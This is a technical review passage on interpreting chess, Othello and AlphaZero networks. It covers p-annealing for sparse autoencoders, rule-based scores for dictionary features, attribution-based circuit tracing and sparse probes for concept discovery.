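Karvonen and colleagues also wanted to use the scores to improve training. The ideal sparsity penalty would be L0, the number of active features. But L0 jumps from 0 to 1 as a feature turns on and is flat everywhere else, so it gives gradient-based training no useful direction. The L1 penalty is easy to optimise but causes shrinkage. p-annealing starts with L1 and gradually moves towards L0, using the penalty

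λ(f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + …).

At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty. As p approaches 0, every active feature contributes close to 1 regardless of its strength, so the sum approaches L0.

Lowering p also changes which features the penalty affects most. At p = 1, the penalty pulls every active feature towards zero equally hard. The pull on a feature of strength f is proportional to p × fᵖ⁻¹, which at p = 0.2 is 0.115 for f = 2 and 1.26 for f = 0.1. Strong features therefore keep nearly their full value, while weak ones tend to disappear.

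Training with a low p from the start works badly because the loss then has many local optima where training can get stuck. Karvonen and colleagues kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps so that the dictionary could reach a reasonable solution. They then lowered p linearly to 0.2 by the end of training, which took about 36,600 steps in all (300 million activations in batches of 8,192).

Changing p also changes the size of the penalty, so they adjusted λ at the same time. Before each change, they computed the total penalty on recent batches with the old and new values of p, then multiplied λ by the ratio of the old total to the new one. If the old total was 10 and the new one 12.5, for example, λ would fall by 20%. With a fixed λ, a penalty strong enough for the end of training was far too weak at the start, and the results were worse than with a constant p.

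The main competing method was the gated autoencoder, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. It addresses shrinkage by splitting the encoder into a gate, which determines which features are on, and a second part, which sets their strengths. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't pull down the strengths. A further loss term trains the gate to select useful features by penalizing errors in reconstructing the activation from the gate's own values. A gated autoencoder needs about 50% more computation per run than a standard one, while an autoencoder trained with p-annealing needs no extra computation once trained.

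Ordinary autoencoders trained with p-annealing consistently beat those trained with a constant L1 penalty, on the older measures and on coverage. They reduced shrinkage about as much as gated autoencoders and had similar coverage, though in some comparisons the gated design recovered more of the network's loss. The two methods can be combined by applying the annealed penalty to the gate.

The improvement in coverage is a little surprising, because lowering p to 0.2 strengthens the incentive to combine facts, and combined features tend to lower coverage. In the earlier example of five Othello discs in a line, the penalty for a combined feature falls from 2.24 under L1 to 1.17 at p = 0.2, while the penalty for separate features stays at 5. Reduced shrinkage and a better choice of features may outweigh this effect, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test why coverage improved.

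*Aligned Training* (2026) later applied p-annealing to dictionaries of 4,096 features for the small language model Pythia-160M, and about 27% of the features were dead. Adding the paper's own training method removed nearly all the dead features and usually improved reconstruction.

### Telling dictionaries apart

A new score is most useful if it can separate dictionaries that look the same on the old ones. Coverage and board reconstruction did this most clearly for dictionaries of different sizes. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features were equally good on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones scored higher on both new measures. Part of the increase in coverage could come from how it is calculated, because it uses the best feature for each fact and a larger dictionary offers more candidates. Board reconstruction is harder to inflate this way, because the researchers choose features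 on one set of games and score them on another.

The new scores also agreed with the old ones. They were highest for dictionaries that recovered most of the network's loss with few active features and would have gained little from using more. Karvonen and colleagues had found the features from these dictionaries the easiest to interpret by hand. The tests take under five minutes per dictionary.

Evidence that the scores can separate different designs is weaker. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a design that trains nested sets of features, from small to large, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself. On the chess network, this design's best scores were similar to those of standard, p-annealed, gated and TopK autoencoders. It did slightly worse when more than about 150 features were active, which the paper suggests may be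 because 150 is a large number for a 512-dimensional residual stream. These results are compatible with the advantage Karvonen and colleagues found for p-annealing, since methods can differ at a given sparsity and still reach similar best scores. But a researcher who tunes each method carefully may find little difference between their scores.

Unequal sparsity can distort comparisons between dictionary designs. The eight designs that Cao and colleagues compared had between 33 and 1,808 active features per input at their default settings. The researchers used coverage, board reconstruction and two older measures to find each design's best setting, then averaged the sparsity of those settings to get a common target of about 219 active features.

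They then tested the dictionaries on a task that neither score measures, detecting illegal moves by how far the network's activations shift from one move to the next. The detector had an AUROC of 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the features of the best dictionary, a gated one. Several other dictionaries also beat the raw activations. This is some evidence that dictionary features can be useful for more than matching a list of facts, although the distributions for legal and illegal moves still overlapped heavily.

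### What the scoring leaves out

Both scores depend on the researchers' list. The rook-threat feature is one of the paper's best examples, but the strategy list has no entry for rook threats, so the feature counts toward the scores only if it happens to match another entry. A dictionary with many such features could still score badly. Zhang's rule search on each Othello feature avoids this problem, but it still depends on which facts it can combine.

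The main lists contain no properties for empty squares. At least half of a chess board is always empty, so a dictionary that predicted no pieces would get most squares right if empty squares counted, but it scores zero under the actual rule. All nine facts that Huben's first autoencoder detected concerned empty squares, so they would not have counted here.

Karvonen and colleagues also excluded chess pieces that are still on their starting squares, since anyone who knows how many moves have passed can guess where most of those pieces are. To check how much this mattered, they scored an autoencoder on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.01 with the exclusion and 0.52 without it. The published chess scores therefore cover only pieces that have moved, whose positions are harder to guess.

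Karvonen and colleagues also scored chess activations only at the full stop after each move number, just before White moves. On these turns, a feature for "my" pieces is always a feature for white pieces. One feature appeared to detect a knight on either e2 or e7. The researchers think it may mean "enemy knight on the e-file, one square from the enemy's back rank", which is e7 when White is to move and e2 when Black is. On White's turns, it detects only a black knight on e7.

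As a result, the scores don't cover Black's turns or the characters within a move. Kutasov and Steinberg sorted the features of one dictionary by the kind of character they fired on, such as full stops, spaces or piece letters, and nearly half were associated with a single kind. Features that fire only on characters the scores leave out can't affect the chess results, however clear their meaning.

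The chess network was also trained to imitate people, not to win. Representing a fork is useful to it only when that helps predict a human's move, and many players overlook forks. A low score on a strategy property may therefore reflect gaps in what the network represents more than flaws in the dictionary. This can't explain every low score, because the chance to capture a queen should strongly affect a human's next move, yet the probe for that property scored only 0.66.

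### Neurons, other chess networks and other games

Researchers can measure coverage and board reconstruction on any set of activations inside a network, including its own neurons, without a dictionary. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained eight-layer chess networks and scored the MLP neurons of the sixth layer directly. A standard network with 4,096 neurons in that layer scored 0.356 on coverage and 0.608 on reconstruction. Both scores are far higher than those of dictionaries for an untrained network, so a good part of what a dictionary finds may already be visible in single neurons.

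When Yang and colleagues widened the MLP to 8,192 neurons, coverage rose to 0.53. An autoencoder with 4,096 features, trained on the residual stream of a network with a quarter as many neurons, scored 0.45. The two setups had similar total parameter counts. Widening the layer may therefore work better than training a dictionary when designing a new network, but it doesn't help with a network that already exists.

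The paper's own design, MoE-X, splits the MLP into several smaller networks called experts and sends each input to the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. It scored 0.428 on coverage and 0.840 on reconstruction, compared with 0.424 and 0.734 for an ordinary mixture of experts. The higher reconstruction score means that more neurons were reliable signs of some fact, while the nearly equal coverage scores mean that single neurons were not much better detectors. Some earlier designs meant to be interpretable did worse than the standard network, including SoLU, which scored 0.306 on coverage and 0.343 on reconstruction.

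*Playing Dumb* (2026) used a similar list of facts to decide when to stop training dictionaries of 16,384 features on Maia-2, a chess network that predicts human moves at different skill levels. At regular intervals, the researchers measured how well the features matched 29 board properties, such as checks and open files, and 64 indicators of where pieces stood. They kept the version with the best overall match. Because this selection makes a high score on the same list unsurprising, they used a separate set of concepts for their later experiments.

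Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained dictionaries on networks that play a bargaining game and Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. They did not study chess or Othello or use rule-based scores. Before training each dictionary, they removed the uneven scaling that the network's output layer applies to different directions. This raised the share of variance explained from 0.88 to 0.91 in bargaining and from 0.77 to 0.86 in Goofspiel.

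Xiao and Wilson also tested whether the learned directions could steer the networks' choices. In bargaining, the selected directions worked almost as well as direct steering. In Goofspiel, they had less effect than the best set of random directions, even though reconstruction had improved more there. Both games have exact rules, so researchers could list their properties and test whether the better reconstructions also contain better features.

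## Circuits in Othello transformers traced through dictionary features

Coverage and similar scores show which facts a dictionary's features match, but not how the network computes those facts from the moves. Researchers study this by tracing circuits. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the computation behind a model's behaviour on some task, meaning a small set of components and the connections between them. The components are often attention heads or neurons. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) instead uses dictionary features to trace how a small Othello transformer updates its record of the board.

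### Attribution without patching

Researchers usually find connections by patching, which means changing one activation, rerunning the network and seeing what else changes. This can take a separate run for every candidate feature. The altered activations may also be unlike those the network normally produces, and other components sometimes compensate for the change and hide its effect. He et al. instead run the unaltered network once and split each feature's activation into contributions from earlier features.

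Their network plays on the standard 8×8 board and predicts legal moves with 99.5% accuracy. It has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained a dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. The residual stream is a running sum, so the input to any layer is the starting vector for the move plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Replacing each output with its dictionary features turns this input into a single sum, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each f is a feature's strength and each d is its direction.

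An attention head copies information from earlier moves to the current one. If feature k is active at move j, its contribution through one head to feature Y at move i is

f_k × A_ij × (e_Y · W d_k).

A_ij is the share of move i's attention that goes to move j, W is the head's fixed copying matrix, and e_Y is the encoder row that detects Y. With a strength of 3, an attention share of 0.5 and a last factor of 0.8, the contribution is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The value of Y before its ReLU is the sum of the contributions from all features, moves and heads, plus some constant offsets.

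To compute attention shares, a head scores each pair of moves by multiplying their two vectors through another fixed matrix, M. Both vectors are sums of features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each move, with terms f_k f_l (d_k · M d_l). He and colleagues used this decomposition to study a layer-1 head that attends to the opponent's moves. The pairs that contributed most to one high score combined features indicating that the current move was Black's with features indicating that the earlier move was White's. A softmax function converts all the scores for a move into shares that add up to 1, so each share depends on every score. The method explains individual scores but not their relative sizes.

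The MLP is harder to trace because its neurons are nonlinear. Each neuron computes a weighted sum u of its inputs, then outputs u × σ(u), where σ(u) acts as a gate. For a ReLU, the gate is 1 when u is positive and 0 otherwise. He et al. fix the gate at its value for the given input, which makes the neuron's output a simple sum of contributions from its inputs. They treat layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each layer, in the same way.

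Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b + c − 2.5), and features a, b and c all have strength 1. The output is 0.5, and the method attributes 1 to each feature and −2.5 to the constant. These contributions sum to the output, but removing any one feature would make the ReLU's input negative and reduce the output to 0, a drop of 0.5 rather than 1.

The attribution therefore breaks down exactly what happened on one input, apart from the dictionaries' reconstruction errors. It only approximates the effect of removing a feature, because the removal could change the attention shares, the rescaling and the gates.

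To measure how much the MLP approximation matters, He and colleagues compared it with direct patching, which removes one earlier feature and recomputes only the MLP being studied. For 180 MLP features, they listed the top five contributors according to each method. The average overlap (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was 0.68, about the same as when two lists of five share four features.

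The approximation fails on neurons that implement "or", such as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which equals 1 if either feature has strength 1. When a is on, the gate is closed, so the approximation attributes the whole output to the constant. He et al. suspect this happened with one layer-4 feature, whose activation they could trace only to constant offsets. Patching would identify a if it were on alone, but would find neither feature if both were on, because removing one would leave the output unchanged.

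### How the network registers a flipped disc

In one randomly chosen game, White plays d2 on move 6, Black plays c3 on move 7 and White plays b4 on move 8 (He and colleagues write the row before the column). The three squares lie on a diagonal, so move 8 traps the black disc on c3 and flips it. He and colleagues traced the resulting board features backwards, but the circuit is easier to follow in the order the network computes it.

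1. In layer 0, attention retrieves the discs played on moves 6, 7 and 8. Three dictionary features represent them. He and colleagues infer that the attention heads also add whose discs they are.
2. In layer 1, these three features are the largest contributors to MLP feature 379, which indicates that c3 and d4 now belong to the player who has just moved. The MLP works roughly like the three-input neuron above, recognising a flip when it finds a white-black-white line.
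3. In layer 2, attention combines feature 379 with information stored at the two previous moves. A feature at move 6 indicates that d2 is White's. Another at move 7 indicates that c2, d3 and e4 belong to the player who moved then, Black, so at move 8 they count as the opponent's. Together, these produce attention feature 474, which describes six squares at once.

In the last step, head 5 carries information from White's moves and head 2 carries information from Black's, for which "own" and "opponent's" have to swap. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) also describes attention layers copying the colour of each disc from previous moves. But Maar proposed and then disproved a theory of how the MLPs determine which discs flip, so the explanation of a single flip on c3 may not describe the general mechanism.

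He et al. do not claim that the circuit applies beyond this input. The circuit is also much smaller than the computation it summarises. The three main contributors account for only a small part of feature 474's activation, and most of the other contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning. About 1,000 features are active at each move across all the dictionaries.

That number is high partly because the sparsity penalty was too weak, as He and colleagues acknowledge. In some later MLPs, nearly 128 features were active on an average input. The vectors being decomposed have only 128 dimensions, so those dictionaries hardly simplified them. About three quarters of the features in each dictionary were dead.

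The features included every type that earlier probes had found. Layer-0 features responded to the current move, and middle-layer features responded to which player owned a disc. In the last layer, attention features indicated empty squares and MLP features indicated legal moves, such as "b3 is legal". These results are consistent with Huben's low count, because He et al. didn't measure how many squares had an accurate detector of each type.

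### A rule for every feature

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, avoids the frozen MLP gates by replacing each MLP with a transcoder, and tests this on the language model GPT-2 Small. Reconstruction errors still enter the circuit as uninterpretable inputs.

Even an exact circuit is of little use if its features have no clear meaning. Zhang tests how often features have a clear meaning by searching for rules on the 6×6 board. The six-layer transformer learned from about 5.7 million random games. Its accuracy is 99.62%, measured as the average share of its k most probable moves that are legal when a position has k legal moves.

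Zhang trained a transcoder and a residual-stream autoencoder for each layer, both with 8,192 features. Every feature has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it, so the number of active features can vary with the position. In early trials, a TopK rule, which fixes that number, made the features much harder to interpret.

Zhang trained the dictionaries end to end, inserting one at a time into the frozen network and minimising the network's prediction loss plus a penalty on the number of active features. This loss does not require a transcoder to match the MLP's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the MLP's, such as a shortcut or memorisation. One proposed remedy also penalises differences between the derivatives of the transcoder and the MLP, but Zhang did not use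 it. A rule for one of these features may therefore describe the transcoder more accurately than the original network.

To find the rules, Zhang wrote a list of about 700 yes-or-no facts about the board and the recent moves. A decision tree then predicted whether a feature was active by checking up to ten of these facts, with each check depending on the previous results. Zhang kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best tree if none reached that level. This score rates the best combination of facts found for a given feature, whereas coverage rates the best feature for a given fact.

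Some of the rules are simple. One layer-0 transcoder feature is active until someone plays on either of two particular squares. A layer-1 feature detects endgames, meaning positions with at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves. Several autoencoder features in layers 0 to 3 detect only that a certain square is still empty, like the nine features in Huben's first test.

The F1 scores may be too high for rare features, because Zhang fitted the trees to samples with equal numbers of active and inactive cases. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 positions, and its rule correctly flags 99 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a balanced sample, the F1 is 0.99. Across all 10,000 positions, the rule flags 99 correctly and 99 wrongly, so precision is 0.50 and F1 is 0.66.

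### The decline with depth

The share of transcoder features with an F1 above 0.99 falls from 58.1% in layer 0 to 1.8% in layer 5, while the share of autoencoder features falls from 35.8% to 6.8%. Zhang concludes that early layers encode simple facts and later ones use complex, distributed representations. The pattern is different at a lower cut-off of 0.90.

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 > 0.90 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.99 | Autoencoder, F1 > 0.90 |
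|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

At 0.90, the transcoder's share falls until layer 3 and then recovers most of the loss, while the autoencoder's share rises at first and drops clearly only in the last layer. By the strict measure, the autoencoder's share is lower in layer 5 than in layer 0, even though the number of features with nearly perfect rules is higher (280 compared with 221), because layer 5 has almost seven times as many features in total.

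The lower cut-off also admits accurate rules that are hard to read. Zhang notes that most layer-5 transcoder features above 0.90 need deep, complex trees that people can't really understand.

The decline in features with nearly perfect rules is even steeper among the features the network needs most. Zhang removed the least active transcoder features until accuracy was about to fall below 99.5%, or below the layer's normal level if that was lower. Of the 291 features left in layer 0, 150 had nearly perfect rules. In layer 5, only two of 800 did, although 494 still scored above 0.90. The network could therefore do without nearly all of the last layer's most readable transcoder features.

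### Testing whether the network uses the features

Zhang also edited features to test whether the predicted moves changed as the features' rules implied. All six experiments used the same 32-move game, with squares numbered from 0 to 35.

The clearest result came from two layer-0 transcoder features with the rules "the current move is 32" and "the current move is 18". Swapping their strengths after a move on square 32 made the network predict as though the move had been on 18. The probability of the two moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

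Removing a layer-2 autoencoder feature for "nobody has played on square 16" cut the probability of a move there by more than 90% at all 14 steps where that move was legal, as expected if the network uses the feature to tell that the square is free.

Edits to disc ownership had weaker effects. Zhang removed nine layer-4 transcoder features related to an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move on square 6, which is legal only if that disc is not the opponent's, rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. But the combined probability of two moves that are legal only if the disc is the opponent's fell only from 25.68% to 21.84%. Removing an unrelated feature or making a similar edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect.

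Zhang suggests that the edits in layers 2 and 3 failed because other features or later layers compensated. The partial effect in layer 4 may have a simpler cause. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the board-probe directions from an 8×8 network and trained new probes, which did no better than chance, so that network has no second linear copy of the board at that layer. If the 6×6 network is similar, the nine features probably carry only part of the information about the disc.

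In another experiment, removing a feature with a complicated layer-1 rule improved the predictions, raising the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%. The starting value is surprisingly low for such an accurate network, so the position was probably unusual. Zhang presents the experiments as case studies. They show that the network uses some features as their rules suggest, but one game isn't enough to tell how common this is.

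### Complex features or missing words

A feature may score low because it has no simple meaning, because a single tree is too limited to express its meaning, or because the list of facts lacks the right terms. To test the second explanation, Zhang fitted random forests, which combine the predictions of 100 trees, to the same facts.

A single tree and a forest both scored above 0.90 for about 70% of features. Only the forest did so for 13.3% of transcoder features and 7.7% of autoencoder features. One layer-4 feature depended on at least four facts together, and its score rose from 0.889 with the tree to 1.000 with the forest. Neither method reached 0.90 for 13.1% of transcoder features and 20.0% of autoencoder features. Zhang calls these "Feature Insufficient" and concludes that the list of facts is the main obstacle.

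The test supports a narrower conclusion, that more powerful classifiers would bring few more features up to the 0.90 level. The steep decline is at 0.99, which the comparison doesn't address. A forest's failure also doesn't show that a better list would succeed, because a forest would also fail on a feature with no consistent meaning. The figures don't fully agree with the earlier layer-by-layer scores either, in which a single tree exceeds 0.90 for only about 50% of autoencoder features overall. The thesis does not explain the difference.

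The list provides better evidence for the third explanation. It includes the number of legal moves and their general distribution, but not whether a move on each square is legal. The network has to predict legality, and He and colleagues found features for it in the last MLP of their network. Cao and colleagues could also read legality from the original 8×8 network with linear probes. Their probes distinguished moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves that would be legal only for the other player.

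If its input has no entry for legality, a tree has to work it out from the discs. On a 6×6 board, 12 patterns can make a move in an empty corner legal, because each of three directions can hold one to four enemy discs followed by one of the player's own. A tree with ten questions can cover the common patterns and miss some rare ones. Such a tree would often score above 0.90 but seldom above 0.99, as the trees for the last transcoder layer do. The feature it describes would still have a clear meaning, "this corner is legal", even though the tree was deep and slightly inaccurate.

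This can't explain the whole decline, because Zhang thinks that most of the unexplained layer-4 transcoder features compute which discs flip and in which directions, and the list already has entries for both. It also doesn't explain why half of the layer-0 autoencoder features have no rule above 0.90.

Singh and colleagues found almost the opposite trend in the 8×8 network, without using a dictionary. They fitted decision trees with at most four questions to each MLP neuron, using the contents of the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped as inputs. In layer 5 (of layers 0 to 7), the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Neurons that the trees fitted well were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, where many detect a particular pattern that makes a move legal.

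Zhang argues that Singh and colleagues' rules were less accurate because they described polysemantic neurons instead of dictionary features. But the two sets of scores are not comparable, because Singh and colleagues' main score measures how well a decision tree predicts a neuron's exact activation, while Zhang's F1 measures only how well rules predict whether a feature is active. The opposite trends across layers may also come partly from the choice of cut-off, since Zhang's transcoder results improve after layer 3 at the lower cut-off. Singh and colleagues also found the final layer hard to explain with simple rules.

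They also tested their rules more widely than Zhang did. For each of the 60 playable squares, they took one pattern that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose rules matched it. They then compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 4×4 area, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the matching positions and 0.76% of the others. The effect was specific but usually incomplete, so other parts of the network also contribute to these predictions.

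Adding one legality fact for each square and refitting the trees to Zhang's existing features could settle part of the question. It would show how many of the last layer's features have a simple meaning that the original list of facts could not express.

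## AlphaZero: finding chess concepts unknown to humans and teaching them to grandmasters

Lists of known facts are least adequate for studying a network that plays better than any human, because its most interesting features may have no name. AlphaZero is a natural test case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Researchers checked how much human chess knowledge its network contains. Several of them then looked for knowledge that people lack and tried to teach it to grandmasters. They used sparse methods throughout but did not train a dictionary.

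### Probing for human concepts

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021; journal version 2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied the policy-value network without its tree search. The main part of the network has 20 layers. Each layer outputs 256 channels with one number per square, or 16,384 numbers. Two heads then turn the last layer's output into move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result.

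In this work, a concept is any function c that assigns a number to a position. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation adds up scores for things like king safety, mobility and threats. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. For each concept and layer, they fitted a linear probe with weights w and offset b by minimising the average of

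(w·z + b − c)²

over 100,000 positions from human games, plus an L1 penalty on the weights. Here z is the layer's activation vector. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe's output first passes through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. The penalty sets most weights to zero, so each probe reads only a small part of the layer. This is a different kind of sparsity from a dictionary's, which limits how many features are active on each input.

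Many of the probes worked well. From layer 10 onwards, probes for Stockfish's total score explained more than 75% of its variance once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. Probes also detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, with accuracy rising in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues take this as evidence that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. The same probes did much worse on the raw input and on an untrained network, so training had made the information about these concepts easier to read.

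McGrath and colleagues also examined the most extreme 0.05% of errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score, and found 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore unfinished exchanges because its search plays them out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so its network has to allow for what comes next.

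For many concepts, accuracy levelled off or fell after about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues conclude in the journal version that the list of concepts covers only the earlier layers. The later layers may be choosing between moves or computing something that isn't on the list. A sparse probe can also miss information that is present. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a channel that marks the opponent's queen whenever it can be captured. The sparsity penalty may leave the probe with weights only on the squares where the queen can be captured most often, so the probe would miss a capturable queen elsewhere.

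### Looking for structure without labels

To look beyond the list, McGrath and colleagues tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which is possible because each layer ends with a ReLU. They treated every square as a separate row of 256 numbers, so 10,000 positions gave a table of 640,000 rows. They approximated this table with 36 factors per layer. Each square of a position then has 36 weights, one per factor, and the 64 weights for one factor form a map of the board.

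Some of the maps are easy to read. One factor in layer 3 appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help calculate exchanges. Others trace diagonal moves. One of these, in the first layer, shows only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right. Longer moves appear in later layers because each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so a bishop's path across the board takes several convolutions to compute. Another factor seems to rate the current player's possible moves, with a high weight on a square where an undefended queen can be captured.

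McGrath and colleagues obtained 36 factors in each of the 20 layers, 720 in all, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number, that later activations may no longer correspond to the squares they are aligned with, or that some factors are too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier ones. The interpretations they did give held in most of the randomly selected positions they displayed, but they say that an interpretation needs quantitative tests before it can count as definitive. Such a test would be simple for the layer-3 factor, because a program can count the attackers of every square.

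They also measured how each activation varies with the pieces on the board. If x is 1 when a certain piece stands on a certain square and 0 otherwise, the covariance with activation z is

E[zx] − E[z]E[x],

where E means the average over positions. Suppose White has a pawn on e4 in 30% of positions, and an activation averages 2 in those positions and 1 overall. The covariance is 0.3 × 2 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. If the pawn made no difference to the activation, the covariance would be 0.

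The researchers computed this over 1.4 million grandmaster positions and followed some activations through the network. One activation, aligned with e4, responded to opposing central pawns in all 20 layers, which suggests that the network keeps this information available throughout. Another gradually shifted from responding to an enemy bishop in the centre to responding to an enemy pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 attacking that square.

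An activation can have a high covariance with a piece without detecting it. One first-layer activation responded to a pattern around e4 that occurs mainly in openings. Its covariance map also showed rooks on a1 and a8, far outside the squares that can affect it, because rooks are usually still in the corners then.

### Solving for one concept at a time

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version published in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a more direct way to look for new concepts. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and assume that a vector v in one layer's activation space can represent it. The dot product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z.

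To find v, Schut and colleagues looked for the vector with the smallest L1 norm, |v₁| + |v₂| + …, that satisfies a list of constraints. If people have already labelled positions that contain a concept, each of those positions can supply one constraint on v·z. Schut and colleagues used labelled concepts only to check that the method worked. For new concepts, they took the constraints from AlphaZero's tree search.

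Schut and colleagues compare the line the search chose at a given position with a rejected one that has a clearly lower value estimate or that the search visited less often. They assume that the chosen line follows a plan, and that some concept becomes more present as the plan unfolds than it does in the rejected line. If z₁⁺, z₂⁺, … are the activations along the chosen line and z₁⁻, z₂⁻, … those along the rejected one, the problem is to

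minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every step t up to T.

Concepts found this way are called dynamic because they belong to a sequence of positions. A plan can also aim to avoid something, such as losing a piece. The inequality then points the other way, and the solution is the same with every sign reversed. When a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, the constraints apply only at every second step.

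Many different vectors can satisfy the constraints from a single rejected line, so the researchers add constraints from alternatives that branch off later, after the first move of the chosen line, after the second, and so on, usually stopping five moves before its end. They hope this removes noise and makes v less likely to mix several concepts.

The printed formula is incomplete because a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. A working version must exclude that vector, such as by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 higher than the rejected one at every step. Suppose a layer has three numbers, and the chosen and rejected lines differ by (2, 0, 1) at the first step and (4, −1, 1) at the second. With this rule, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives score differences of 1 and 2. Minimizing the L1 norm selects the first coordinate because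 it can separate the two lines with the smallest weight.

A sparse autoencoder learns all its features at once, and together they have to reconstruct every activation in the training data. Schut and colleagues instead solve a separate problem for each vector. The vectors don't have to reconstruct anything, so two may be nearly identical, and the full set may leave most of the layer undescribed. The method also doesn't limit how often a concept can be present. Its advantage is that it starts from a decision the engine made and looks for a direction that might explain it, whereas an autoencoder trained on single positions gets no information about the search. Contrastive autoencoders later combined the two approaches by training dictionaries on chosen and rejected lines.

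*unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a forum post about the work, groups it with other techniques that find directions by contrasting pairs of examples. These techniques don't require anyone to name the concepts, but they also don't guarantee that a direction means anything. In a layer with 16,384 numbers, some vector can almost always satisfy a few dozen constraints, even if it doesn't correspond to any single concept.

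Finding more positions that fit the vector is only weak evidence that it represents a real concept. Schut and colleagues call a position a prototype of a concept if v·z is at least as high along its chosen line as along a rejected one at every step. Suppose the lines are ten steps long and a meaningless vector has an independent 50% chance of meeting this condition at each step. It would meet the condition at all ten steps in about one in 1,000 positions, so a search through 100,000 positions would find about 100 "prototypes". In practice, neighbouring steps are similar, so chance matches would be more common. The researchers therefore needed other ways to discard meaningless vectors.

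### Where to look

They first narrowed the search to positions and layers where new concepts seemed likely. To choose positions, they took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, a modest gap on the standard scale for chess strength. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' networks preferred different moves. Whatever separates the two versions must have been learned late in training, so it is less likely to be elementary.

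To choose layers, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with grandmaster games, and compared the rank of the two sets of activations, meaning the number of independent directions in each set. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy head, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The two layers in between are much smaller, and their ranks were equal or nearly equal for the two sets. The raw positions also had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so the differences in layers 19 and 23 are not simply due to AlphaZero's games containing more varied positions.

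Schut and colleagues present the higher ranks as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack, but a difference of 3 to 5% is weak support for that claim. Rank counts a direction that barely varies the same as an important one, and a higher rank doesn't show that AlphaZero's directions include all the human ones. They used the result to choose which layers to search, which was reasonable.

### The teachability filter

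Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept was useful to another player by using earlier versions of AlphaZero as students and the fully trained network as teacher. They measured how much of a concept a student had already learned by its overlap with the teacher, which is the share of the concept's prototypes on which both networks give the highest probability to the same move. For each concept, they chose the latest version with an overlap below 0.2. Such a student had learned to play chess but seldom chose the concept's moves.

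They randomly divided the prototypes into a training set and a test set, then trained the student to minimise

Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

over the training positions x. Each π is a network's list of move probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers then measured the overlap again on the test positions.

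An early version of AlphaZero would probably improve after any training on a much stronger version's moves, so the researchers also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, labelled with the teacher's moves. In the examples they show, which use a student with 16,000 steps of prior training, concept prototypes improved play on unseen prototypes much more than random positions did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student did as well on the test positions as versions of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

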